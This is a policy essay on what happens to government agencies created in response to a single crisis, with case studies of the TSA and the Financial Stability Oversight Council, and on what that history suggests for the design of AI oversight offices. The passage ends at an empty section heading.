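# What happens to agencies created for one emergency, and what it means for AI oversight

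## What can happen to an agency after its emergency

An emergency-born agency is one that a government creates, or gives its main powers, in response to a single crisis. The United States set up the Transportation Security Administration after the September 11 attacks and the Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 financial crisis. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what happens to government agencies as they age, mostly using American examples. This debate is newly relevant because governments are building offices to oversee artificial intelligence, as Britain and the United States began to do in 2023.

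Suppose a government opens an AI office because criminals have begun to use AI systems to break into hospital computers. The law names that danger, and the office hires security specialists to test each new model for hacking skill. Ten years later, hospitals have better defences and ministers worry more about something else, perhaps AI systems that help people make pathogens. By then the office may still be testing only for hacking, it may have expanded to test for every kind of danger, it may have shrunk to a few staff, or it may have closed.

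The question is harder than usual for AI because nobody can forecast well what the field will need. Even experts disagree about where the technology is heading, as Stix (2021) pointed out in *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on the design of AI institutions. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, so the early ones will constrain what governments can do later.

### The outcomes

Call the danger that prompted the body its founding threat. Several things can then happen.

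- *Persistence*: the body goes on existing after its emergency has passed, whatever it then does. The Transportation Security Administration was still screening airline passengers two decades after the attacks.
- *Mission drift*: the body's actual work moves away from its founding threat. The work can widen. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) described how the Federal Energy Administration, a temporary agency for the 1973 Arab oil embargo, ended up responsible for car efficiency standards and appliance labels. It can narrow, as it would if the AI office stopped looking at criminals and checked only the software that ministries buy. Or new work can replace the old. The economic historian Robert Higgs gives an example in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009): the War Finance Corporation, which steered capital to American war industries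 in the First World War, turned afterwards to financing farm exports.
- *Outdated mandate*: the legal task stays the same while the danger changes, so the body covers less of it. An inspectorate that keeps the same number of inspectors while the firms it polices multiply is in this position.
- *Withering*: the body still exists in law but has lost its staff, money, leadership or use of its powers. In 2009 the American attorney general, Eric Holder, spoke of deep wounds to his department's civil rights division that would take time to heal.
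- *Termination*: the government abolishes the body, or ends its functions or moves them elsewhere. The Federal Energy Administration went this way in 1977, when a new Department of Energy absorbed it.

Political scientists call an outdated mandate "policy drift", which is easily confused with mission drift but is nearly its opposite. In mission drift the staff change what they do, whereas under an outdated mandate they keep doing the same work while circumstances change.

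### Why emergencies produce agencies

Most proposals for a new government body fail. Higgs compares ordinary politics to a river jammed with logs, because each proposal has organised opponents. A crisis raises the river and breaks the jam. Frightened people demand that officials "do something", though few have a particular measure in mind, and groups that normally block one another let each other's favourite schemes through.

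The trigger is usually called a focusing event, a term that the political scientist John Kingdon coined in 1984 and Thomas Birkland defined more strictly in 1997. In Birkland's definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will draw. School shootings draw a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

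DeLeo and colleagues concluded that Covid-19 did not meet the definition, even though it dominated Congress and the news, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not concentrated in one place. By the same test, a single spectacular AI-assisted attack on a hospital network would qualify, but a slow rise in AI-assisted fraud would not, even if the fraud cost more.

The opening does not last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with the environment as his example, and Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list its five stages:

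1. the problem exists, but the public pays it little attention;
2. the public discovers it with alarm, and with enthusiasm for solving it;
3. people realise what real progress would cost;
4. interest gradually declines;
5. the issue enters a "post-problem" state.

In Simonpoli's (2023) summary, interest declines because some people lose heart, others see that change would threaten their own position, and others get bored, often as a newer issue arrives. In the last stage, interest stays low for a long time, with occasional bursts.

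Anyone who wants a new agency therefore has to get it passed during stage two, and laws from those months tend to be narrow, vague, or both. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) argues that officials under time pressure choose simpler, narrower policies that take less account of uncertainty. It derives this from a model of self-interested officials and offers no data for it. In Higgs's account, the laws are vague because the public has no instructions to give officials and so leaves them discretion, and because every faction wants its own scheme in the bill. Many of those schemes are old. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, was mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long sought. So the threat named in an emergency statute can be a poor guide to what its powers were designed for.

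### Four expectations about what comes next

The best-known answer is Higgs's ratchet, in which government grows at some rate before a crisis, expands sharply when the crisis comes, and stays at the new level while the crisis lasts. It then shrinks, but remains larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its earlier rate.

In Higgs's account, a crisis programme creates what political scientists call an iron triangle: an agency, the legislative committees that oversee and fund it, and the private interests that profit from it. People fight harder to keep a benefit than they fought to get it, so all three defend the programme when the emergency ends. They can redefine the threat, as he thinks American military leaders did when they turned from Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union after 1945. They can also give the agency another mission.

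Economists have objected to Higgs's ratchet thesis that emergencies only briefly interrupt a trend set by deeper causes, and that spending often shows no lasting jump. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that they measure the wrong thing, because the lasting effects are on the scope of government, its institutions, and the habits of mind of people who served in the crisis. He may well be right, but habits of mind are hard to measure, which makes the thesis harder to refute. The thesis also concerns government as a whole. Higgs claims only that some emergency agencies remain, perhaps under new names or inside older departments, so the closing of any one agency is little evidence against him.

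Downs argued in 1964 that bureaus rarely die once they exist. As they age, he wrote, their officials care less about performing the function well and more about maintaining the organisation, and they expand its scope. Herbert Kaufman, whose 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* opened the modern debate, listed the protections such officials have, including a statute, friendly committees and clients who would miss the service, but he also listed hazards. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, called abolition emotionally unpalatable and politically difficult.

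The Federal Energy Administration gained new duties after the five-month embargo that prompted it had ended. Its administrator, Frank Zarb, argued that the risk remained, telling audiences that there had been three embargo situations in 15 or 20 years and little reason to think there would not be another. Congress kept passing energy laws and had no other agency to carry them out, so by its expiry date in 1976 the agency had taken on oil price decontrol, an emergency oil stockpile and coal conversion. Forty-six of its staff worked only on dealings with Congress. Congress extended the agency for 18 months, less than half as long as the agency had wanted. The Washington Monthly article is a polemic against bureaucrats, but not all of its details suggest they were cynical. It says the agency was full of people who believed in their work, and that Zarb's officials opposed a senator's amendment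 that would in effect have favoured one businessman's refinery, even though they needed the Senate's goodwill at the time.

A third group of scholars looks less at the officials than at the rules. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define drift as a change in a policy's effects caused by the failure to update it as circumstances change. In their simplest example, a minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation loses value every year while the text of the law stays the same. They distinguish drift from "conversion", in which officials use existing rules for a new purpose, and "layering", in which legislators add a new policy on top of the old one, because both of those require someone to act.

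Sometimes that inaction is deliberate. Those who benefit when a rule no longer fits the world have good reason to block an update, and blocking is easier than legislating and attracts less notice. But drift can also happen because legislators have other priorities. It is more likely when parties are polarised, when many actors hold a veto, and when the law has no provision for updating itself. An AI office with a statutory definition of "dangerous model" from its founding year would be vulnerable on all three counts. Companies whose newer products fell outside the definition would have little reason to want it rewritten.

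The last expectation, that the agency withers, follows from Downs's attention cycle but fits poorly with his view of bureaus. If public interest collapses, ministers gain little by protecting the budget, vacancies go unfilled, and the office withers. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs left it unclear whether governments act before the interest fades. If they do, they leave behind agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct" when people stop caring.

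Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of American federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In the five areas where they could compare before and after, activity fell after the peak but stayed on average 66 percent higher than before it. Much of the later activity was replacing existing bodies. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. One reason they give is that governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes and have to correct them later. These figures fit Higgs's account better than they fit a simple fading away. But they record only changes to the organisation chart, so an agency that kept its name but lost half its staff would not appear in them.

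In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, Sitaraman (2025) explains why such a loss is hard to reverse. A government can dismiss its specialists quickly, but it cannot quickly hire people with decades of experience, so a later government that wants the office back may need years to restore it. He thinks the American state has been losing capacity since roughly the moon landings, which conflicts with the view that government only grows. Both accounts can still be true if laws and powers accumulate while the ability to use them declines.

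Ten years after the founding, an observer who believed one of these accounts would expect to find the following.

| Account | Money and staff | What the staff work on | The legal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet (Higgs) | Below the crisis peak, above the earlier trend | A redefined threat or a new mission | Emergency powers remain, here or in a successor |
| Self-preserving bureau (Downs, Kaufman) | Stable or growing | More and more subjects, with disputes over territory | Grows, often at the officials' own urging |
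| Policy drift (Galvin and Hacker) | May hold steady | The same tasks as at the start | Unchanged, while attempts to amend it fail or never begin |
| Fading attention (Downs's cycle) | Falling, with short recoveries after new incidents | Little, for want of people | Unchanged and largely unused |

An agency with steady funding could fit any of the accounts in the first three rows, and only its daily work and its statute would show which.

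### A body and its purpose can part

An organisation can outlive the reason it was created. The American government created the Emergency Fleet Corporation in the First World War to build merchant ships that would carry supplies to Europe. It kept building them after the armistice. Under a 1920 law it became a government-owned shipping line, and it was renamed the Merchant Fleet Corporation.

In energy policy, by contrast, a series of agencies took over the aim of making the United States less vulnerable to an oil cut-off. President Nixon created a Federal Energy Office in 1973, the Federal Energy Administration replaced it in 1974, and the Department of Energy followed in 1977. Peters and Hogwood call this "succession", as distinct from termination, where nothing replaces the body. Of the 33 successions they found in energy across half a century, 26 fell between 1970 and mid-1982.

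The United States closed either two energy agencies in those years or none, depending on how termination is defined. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, found that scholars who study political control tend to count most reorganisations as terminations, sometimes even a change of name, because each is an act of power over the agency. Scholars who study the institution itself count only outright disbandment. This partly explains why Kaufman found that most federal bodies of 1923 still existed fifty years later, while Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 percent of those created since 1946 had been terminated.

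Neither definition includes the body's purpose. The Australian Wheat Board, one of the cases that Kuipers and colleagues discuss, began as a respected institution rooted in the collective values of farming. Over time it became an international grain trader willing to sell wheat by almost any means, until the scandal over the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq ended it. Under the institutional definition, it counted as a survivor until then. An AI office that kept its name but stopped testing models would also count as a survivor, while many studies would count an office as dead if a ministry absorbed it with its staff and programme intact. Kuipers and colleagues propose recording each transition instead of describing agencies as alive or dead.

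## The Transportation Security Administration after the September 11 attacks

Until 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers at American airports and hired contractors to do it. Jeff Price, an aviation security expert quoted in Ramirez Uribe's *What to know about TSA Gold+* (2026), recalls that the airlines hired the cheapest screeners they could find and met federal standards that were inadequate. He blames the standards more than the screeners.

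On 11 September 2001 nineteen hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Less than ten weeks later President Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inside the Department of Transportation. In 2003 the agency moved to the new Department of Homeland Security.

The House and Senate disagreed about who should employ the screeners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the House version would have had uniformed federal agents supervise private contractors. The final Act made the screeners federal employees, but it allowed up to five airports to try private screeners from late 2002 and any airport to apply to use them two years later. In 2026 this exception became central to an argument about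 the agency's future.

### A wide mandate with narrow deadlines

The Act made the head of TSA responsible for security in "all modes of transportation", which takes in railways, buses and pipelines as well as aircraft. But its main deadlines concerned airports:

- within 60 days, a system for screening every checked bag, by hand or with dogs if there were no machines;
- within three months, the transfer of aviation security from the Federal Aviation Administration to TSA;
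- within a year, enough federal screeners for every commercial airport;
- by 31 December 2002, enough explosive-detection machines to scan every checked bag.

The Act required a system for cargo planes "as soon as practicable" rather than by a fixed date, and it set no comparable dates for trains or pipelines. An agency that has one year to staff several hundred airports will spend that year hiring screeners, and afterwards it has a large workforce to pay. Screening was also more practical at airports, because air passengers already arrive early and pass through a few controlled doors, while commuters at a railway station do not.

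Spending on transportation security still favors airport screening over public transport. For the 2027 budget year, a House subcommittee proposed $11.3 billion for the TSA, including $6.1 billion for frontline screeners, according to *Key Airport Priorities Included in House DHS Subcommittee FY27 Funding Recommendations* from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), which lobbies for airports. The same bill included $88 million in security grants for public transport, about a seventieth of the money for screeners, according to APTA's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 DHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

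Congress also gave TSA an unusual emergency power. If the agency's head decides that an order must be issued immediately to protect transport, the head can skip public notice and the cost-benefit analysis that presidents normally require. The order stays in force unless a board drawn from several departments disapproves it. For ordinary rules, TSA must consider whether the cost is excessive for the security gained, but it can skip estimating the lives saved if it judges that an estimate isn't feasible.

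### Rules added one plot at a time

Today's airport checkpoint procedures are largely responses to failed attacks. TSA's *Timeline* lists the agency's measures alongside the plots, so readers can see how quickly each measure followed.

| Plot | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Reid tries to light explosives in his shoes, December 2001 | All passengers take off their shoes, August 2006 | Over four and a half years |
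| Plan to blow up at least ten transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, August 2006 | Ban on liquids in hand luggage, eased the next month to containers of up to 3.4 ounces | Same month |
| Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tries to set off a bomb in his underwear, December 2009 | Full-body scanners, about 500 by the end of 2010 | Three months |
| Bombs hidden in printer cartridges on two cargo planes, October 2010 | No printer cartridges in hand luggage | One month |

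The cartridge bombs were sent as freight, so the ban on carrying cartridges into the cabin addressed a variation on the plot. TSA's list also includes the suspension of air freight from Yemen, where the bombs came from. The shoe rule came long after Reid's attempt, in the same month as the liquids ban, and TSA attributes it to intelligence about a continuing threat. TSA had been testing the scanners since 2007, and the underwear bomb led it to expand the pilot into a national programme in 2010, which broadly fits Higgs's account of old schemes.

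Removing a security rule is harder than adding one, because an official who drops a precaution will be blamed if someone then exploits the gap and gets little credit if nothing happens. TSA avoided this problem by exempting people instead of repealing rules. In 2011 it began PreCheck, which gives travellers who pass a background check a lighter inspection and lets them keep their shoes on. By early 2023 PreCheck had more than 15 million members. Other travellers had to take off their shoes until July 2025, when the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the rule after almost nineteen years, citing better scanning technology and the other layers of security.

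The liquids rule was more durable. TSA made an exception for hand sanitiser in March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and restored the old limit in May 2023 when the public health emergency ended.

These measures are not mission drift, because the Act ordered screening for explosives from the beginning, and looking for a bomb in a shoe was as much a part of TSA's job as looking for a knife. However, most of what the checkpoints find has little to do with terrorism. By mid-December 2022, officers had stopped a record 6,301 firearms that year, 88 percent of them loaded. TSA responded by raising the fine, which makes sense if most of the owners are careless travellers.

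### Work beyond the checkpoint

TSA's work has also expanded, sometimes into areas the Act had always covered on paper. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the agency set up roving VIPR teams to patrol railway stations and public transport. They never approached the scale of the airport operation. The House Appropriations Committee proposed eliminating their funding for 2026, as the administration had asked, according to AAAE's *FY26 DHS Appropriations Report Released*. The committee had recommended the same a year earlier.

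Pipelines are a stronger case of TSA's role widening. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals attacked its computers. Until then TSA had relied on voluntary security guidelines for pipelines. Within weeks it used its emergency power to issue binding orders, and a second set in July 2021 required operators to adopt specific protections against hackers. TSA renewed those orders in 2022 and 2023. It also set similar requirements for railways and, in March 2023, for airports and airlines.

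So an emergency power written in 2001 with hijackers and bombers in mind became the basis for regulating the computer security of fuel companies. There is a good case for this wider use, because the Act covers pipelines and no other agency was ready to act as quickly. But emergency rules tend to stay in place. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee complained that TSA's emergency cybersecurity requirements for aviation had been in place for years without a long-term plan, and urged the agency to replace them with a normal programme on which airports and airlines could comment (AAAE, *House FY27 DHS Appropriations Report Released*, 2026).

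TSA's use of passenger data has moved furthest from the threat the agency was created to address. The Act told TSA to have airlines check passenger lists for people who might threaten aviation or national security, and by June 2010 the agency was checking every passenger on the flights its Secure Flight system covered. In December 2025 the New York Times reported that since March of that year TSA had also been sending lists of travellers, several times a week, to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which compares the names with its own records of people it wants to deport. Galvin and Hacker call this kind of change conversion. Congress did not have to vote on it, and a passenger in the queue would not notice it.

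TSA used to verify for free the identity of travellers who had lost their documents. In February 2026 it began charging them for a service called ConfirmID. The House committee objected that no law authorised the fee, and its bill would forbid the charge.

### Does the screening work?

In 2015 investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general posed as passengers and tried to take mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints. Screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results obtained by ABC News. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester by hand missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head and said that such numbers never look good out of context.

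Johnson was partly right. The testers knew the procedures and were looking for weak spots, so the result doesn't predict how an ordinary criminal would fare. But bad luck can't explain a 96 percent failure rate over seventy attempts. When the inspector general's staff repeated the exercise in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80 percent.

TSA's main reply is that the checkpoint is only one of about twenty layers, which also include intelligence work, checks on passenger lists, air marshals, locked cockpit doors and the passengers themselves. The arithmetic behind this is sound. If five layers work independently and each stops only 30 percent of attempts, an attacker's chance of getting past all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent.

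But the same argument would justify any layer, however weak or expensive. Setting a budget requires knowing how much each layer adds to the others, and at what cost. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller tried to work this out in *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* (2008). They assumed that without the new measures the country would suffer an attack on the scale of September 11 once a decade, or about 300 deaths a year. They then estimated how much of that risk each measure removed after allowing for the others.

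They estimated that reinforced cockpit doors removed about a sixth of the risk, preventing 50 deaths a year. The doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. They estimated that air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, removed about a sixtieth of the risk, preventing five deaths a year at a cost of some $900 million, or $180 million per life saved. American regulators at the time usually accepted a cost of between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

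The weak point is that both fractions are the analysts' own judgements, since there were too few attacks to measure either. Still, the air marshals would have to be 18 times as effective as Stewart and Mueller supposed just to reach the upper end of the regulators' range. The doors would meet the regulators' standard even if their estimated effectiveness were several times too high. Every airline had met the door requirement by April 2003, and by then the method the hijackers used in 2001 had become much harder to repeat.

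In a later study of body scanners, the same two researchers counted economic losses as well as deaths. They put the scanners' cost at $1.2 billion a year and assumed that the scanners cut the risk from a bomb carried by a passenger by 5 to 10 percent. On average, the benefits exceeded the cost only if, without the scanners, more than one such attack would start from an American airport every two years.

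Defenders of the scanners can answer that this leaves out people the scanners deterred from trying an attack. The objection is fair but nearly impossible to test, because someone who gives up leaves no record. But if the scanners lead a bomber to attack a train instead, they make flying safer without making the country safer, and TSA has spent little on train security.

The evidence against behaviour detection is stronger. From 2007 TSA expanded a programme in which officers watched passengers for signs of fear, stress or deception and picked some out for extra checks. The programme had cost about $900 million by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed it in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). GAO looked at four reviews, covering more than 400 studies over sixty years, which found that people who judge deception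 from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. The Department of Homeland Security cited its own study, in which the programme had done better than random selection, but GAO found flaws in the study's design.

The department rejected the recommendation to limit funding, but within a few years TSA abolished the specialist post and moved the officers back among the ordinary screeners.

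### Unpaid screeners and a push for private ones

TSA is busier than ever. In 2025 it screened more than 906 million passengers, and on 30 November it set a daily record of 3.1 million, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). Its funding has been less dependable. When Congress fails to pass a funding law in time, screeners have to keep working without pay until it does. This happened for 43 days in October and November 2025. During that time TSA lost over 1,100 screeners and airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights, some because the aviation regulator had ordered cuts to flight schedules.

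In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security lost its funding again, this time for 76 days. *Turbulence in the Airline Industry*, a Georgetown Law article, calls this the longest shutdown in American history. As queues grew, the administration sent immigration officers to airports. AAAE's *House Republicans Refuse to Consider Senate-Passed DHS Funding Bill* (2026) reported that in late March President Trump ordered the department to pay TSA's staff without waiting for Congress.

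The shutdown gave supporters of private screening a new argument. Twenty airports, including San Francisco, already use contractors under the exception Congress wrote in 2001, and those airports kept paying their screeners. The New York Times found shorter queues there. But the head of Dallas Fort Worth airport, which uses federal screeners, told Congress that his airport had also avoided long waits, so the type of employer does not fully explain the difference.

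Private screening had been each airport's own choice, but the administration's 2027 budget request asked for $477 million to move every airport in TSA's two smallest categories to private screeners. By the screeners' union's count, this would bring private screening to about 220 of the country's roughly 440 commercial airports. The change would have cut more than 4,000 TSA posts, about one in twelve of the officers the union represents. TSA estimated the saving at $52 million, less than half a percent of its budget. Savings that small suggest that the main reason for the plan was a view about who should do the screening.

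In May 2026 TSA also launched a voluntary programme, Gold+, which would have let contractors buy and maintain the screening equipment as well as run the checkpoints. The union said this would return airports to pre-September 11 conditions. The comparison is loose, because before 2001 the airlines chose the contractors and federal standards were low, whereas under Gold+ TSA would still have written the rules and supervised the work. Tampa and Charleston signed up to explore the programme. *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’* (Vasile, 2026) reports that Tampa withdrew in August and that TSA dropped the programme hours later, before any airport had switched. TSA promised an "evolved" version of the older scheme instead but did not explain what that would be.

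Congress has not agreed to make small airports use private screening. The House bill for 2027 leaves the requirement out, although the committee's report tells TSA to look for savings through more private screening. The bill would cut the agency's budget by $347 million, about 3 percent. But neither chamber had finished its funding bills by early December 2026, and the government was running on a temporary law that expires on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Government shutdown odds*), so the next Congress may well settle the matter.

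The 2026 dispute is weak evidence that TSA is contracting. Congress had already refused a request to cut the screening workforce sharply in the 2026 budget, according to AAAE's *House Passes FY26 DHS Appropriations Bill To End Shutdown*. This looks a good deal like Higgs's iron triangle. The union wants to keep the jobs, and the airports want TSA to keep staffing exit lanes and helping to pay for airport police, both of which the House bill would have it do. But these allies have not protected all the money from the security fee that air passengers pay. Congress uses about $1.6 billion of it a year to reduce the deficit, according to AAAE's *Administration Officials Discuss DHS Shutdown and FY27 Budget Request at House Hearing*.

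Even if the small airports had to switch, contractors would still screen passengers there under TSA's rules. The agency would have fewer staff, but the work Congress created it to do in 2001 would continue. TSA has therefore kept addressing the threat it was founded to counter. Its mission has drifted in secondary areas, in pipeline cybersecurity and above all in passenger data, where it can take on a new purpose without hiring anyone or asking Congress for a new law.

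## The Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 crisis

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The council last used its strongest power in December 2014, whereas the Transportation Security Administration uses its main power on more than two million travellers a day. Congress has not taken the council's power away, and the council still meets every few months, publishes reports and employs about thirty people.

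### The gap after AIG

In 2008 each American financial regulator watched one kind of business. Bank regulators watched banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission watched brokers and markets, and the states watched insurers. The insurance group AIG did not fit this arrangement. One of its subsidiaries had sold banks protection against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages. State insurance regulators had no authority over that subsidiary, and the parent company's federal supervisor was a small agency that mostly dealt with savings banks.

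When the mortgage securities lost value, AIG's customers demanded cash that it did not have. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent it $85 billion in September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The Fed feared that AIG's failure would bring down the banks that were counting on its promises. No regulator had been responsible for noticing that danger.

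The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for risks to the financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council. Its other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an insurance expert appointed by the president. State regulators attend without a vote. The council can gather information, warn of risks and recommend that an agency tighten its rules, but the agency does not have to follow the recommendation.

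The council's one binding power over a company like AIG is designation. Its members can vote to place a financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which must then set standards for the company's capital, cash reserves and plans for an orderly bankruptcy. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, so an official whom the president can dismiss at any time can block it.

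### How a designation works

The Act allows designation if the company's size, its mix of activities or "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The members must consider ten factors, including how much the company has borrowed, how much of that debt is due soon, its ties to other large firms, and how closely other regulators already watch it.

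The council has changed the details several times, but the main steps, as the Federal Register (2026) sets them out, have stayed much the same since 2019:

1. The council notifies the company that it is under review, at least 60 days before voting on whether to go further. Staff work from public information and regulators' files, and the company can send in material if it wishes.
2. If the members vote to continue, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research collects internal data from the company, such as its exposure to other firms.
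3. The members vote on a proposed designation, with the two-thirds majority and the chair's support.
4. The company can ask for a closed hearing to contest the proposal.
5. The members vote again, with the same majority. If they designate the company, it can ask a federal court to cancel the decision.
6. The council reviews the designation every year and must withdraw it if the company no longer meets the legal test.

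The council can drop the case along the way if the company or its existing regulator has dealt with the risk.

### The four companies and the MetLife ruling

The council has designated four companies: AIG and GE Capital (General Electric's lending arm) in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. The case for designating AIG and GE Capital was easy to understand, since both had needed government help in the crisis. MetLife had come through 2008 in much better shape, and the council designated it because of what might happen if it got into serious trouble.

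The council argued that MetLife's trading partners could suffer large losses, that the company might have to sell assets so fast that it disrupted markets, that existing regulators could not prevent either, and that the company's complexity would make it slow to wind up. MetLife had learned in July 2013 that it was under serious consideration. Over the next 17 months it met council staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The members voted 9 to 1 to designate it, with the insurance expert dissenting.

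MetLife was the only one of the four designated companies to sue. It won in March 2016, which many observers had not expected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer agreed that the council had the authority to designate an insurer like MetLife but cancelled the designation (Collyer 2016, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*).

One problem was that the council had departed from its own 2012 guidance on how it would use the power. The guidance listed heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and weak regulation as signs that a company was vulnerable to distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed the company was already in distress and considered only what would follow. The council had also promised to look for harm severe enough to damage the wider economy, but it added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without estimating how much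 they would lose. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but the council denied that it had changed anything.

Collyer also held that the council should have weighed the cost of designation to MetLife. Cost is not among the ten factors, but the Act also directs the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. Nine months before her ruling, the Supreme Court had held in a case about power-plant pollution that regulators deciding whether a rule is "appropriate" must normally pay some attention to cost. Collyer accepted MetLife's argument that cost was related to risk because billions of dollars in new expenses could weaken the company.

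The order of events under the Act weakens her reasoning. The Federal Reserve writes the standards after the council designates a company, and in 2014 it had written none for insurers, so the council could not have estimated their cost. But the missing standards also weaken the council's case, because it had claimed benefits from rules that did not yet exist.

The ruling did not settle whether MetLife was dangerous. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that it contradicted the lessons of the crisis, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2016) correctly replied that Collyer had ruled on the quality of the council's decision, not on the company. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government said it would appeal. In January 2018, under a new administration, the government dropped the case, so no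 higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

The council itself released the other three. GE Capital went first, in June 2016, after selling businesses until its assets had fallen by more than half. The power was supposed to work this way, by giving companies that wanted to escape the extra supervision a reason to become less dangerous. The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. AIG had also shrunk a great deal since the crisis. Prudential had not, and the main change in its case was the council's own view of the risk. The council has had no designated companies since then, and the Federal Reserve never finished its special standards for the insurers before the last one was released.

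### Changing the power by guidance

The Dodd-Frank Act still grants the designation power in the same terms, but the council's guidance has changed since 2018. The council can rewrite that guidance without Congress, and did so in 2019 and 2023. On 25 March 2026, its members voted unanimously to propose a third rewrite, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the meeting.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
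|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the council try other regulators first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits of designation justify its costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the council assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes, on Collyer's reading | Yes | No | Yes |
| What harm counts as a threat? | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

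The council calls trying other regulators first an activities-based approach. If many firms are making the same risky kind of loan, the council asks the agencies that regulate those firms to deal with the loans. It considers a single company only if that fails. In the 2019 version of the approach, the council expected to do this only rarely, for example when no existing regulator had authority over the risky activity.

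The cost-benefit test is hard to pass. Suppose a financial crisis would cost $5 trillion, and designating a company would lower the annual chance of a crisis by 1 in 10,000. The benefit is $500 million a year. If the reduction is 1 in 100,000, the benefit is $50 million, and nobody has data that could tell the two apart. In the 2026 proposal, the council acknowledges that such benefits are hard to quantify and would allow members to weigh them without a number. To estimate costs, it suggests using the rules for banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in for standards the Federal Reserve has yet to write. That would be reasonable for a company that behaves like a bank, but it is of little use for an insurer.

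The guidance is not legally binding, but it matters a great deal, largely because of Collyer's ruling. A court can cancel a designation if the council ignores its own guidance without explaining why, so every extra test the council promises to apply gives a company another ground for suing. The council could change the guidance again to designate companies quickly, but in 2019 it also bound itself to ask for public comment before changing it.

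Each version followed a change of Treasury Secretary. Steven Mnuchin chaired the council in 2019, Janet Yellen in 2023 and Scott Bessent in 2026. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell was a member for all three votes, which suggests that the regulators' opinions mattered less than the Treasury Secretary's.

The 2026 proposal also goes beyond the 2019 version. After first reviewing a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to reduce the danger, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. It would also, for the first time, count "impediments to economic growth" as a possible risk to financial stability (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Bessent had explained this idea in a letter with the council's 2025 annual report, arguing that stability depends on growth and that regulators rarely consider the combined burden of their rules (summarised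 in ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

The argument has some merit, because borrowers default more often in a weak economy and heavy rules on banks can push lending to firms that nobody supervises. But Congress created the council to find gaps in regulation, and it would now also look for places where there is too much.

As of the latest public record, the proposal is not final. Comments closed on 14 May. According to the U.S. Treasury, the council was still working towards a final version in July. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) records no vote on the proposal at the September meeting. The 2023 guidance applies until the council adopts a new text.

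### A committee that did not meet

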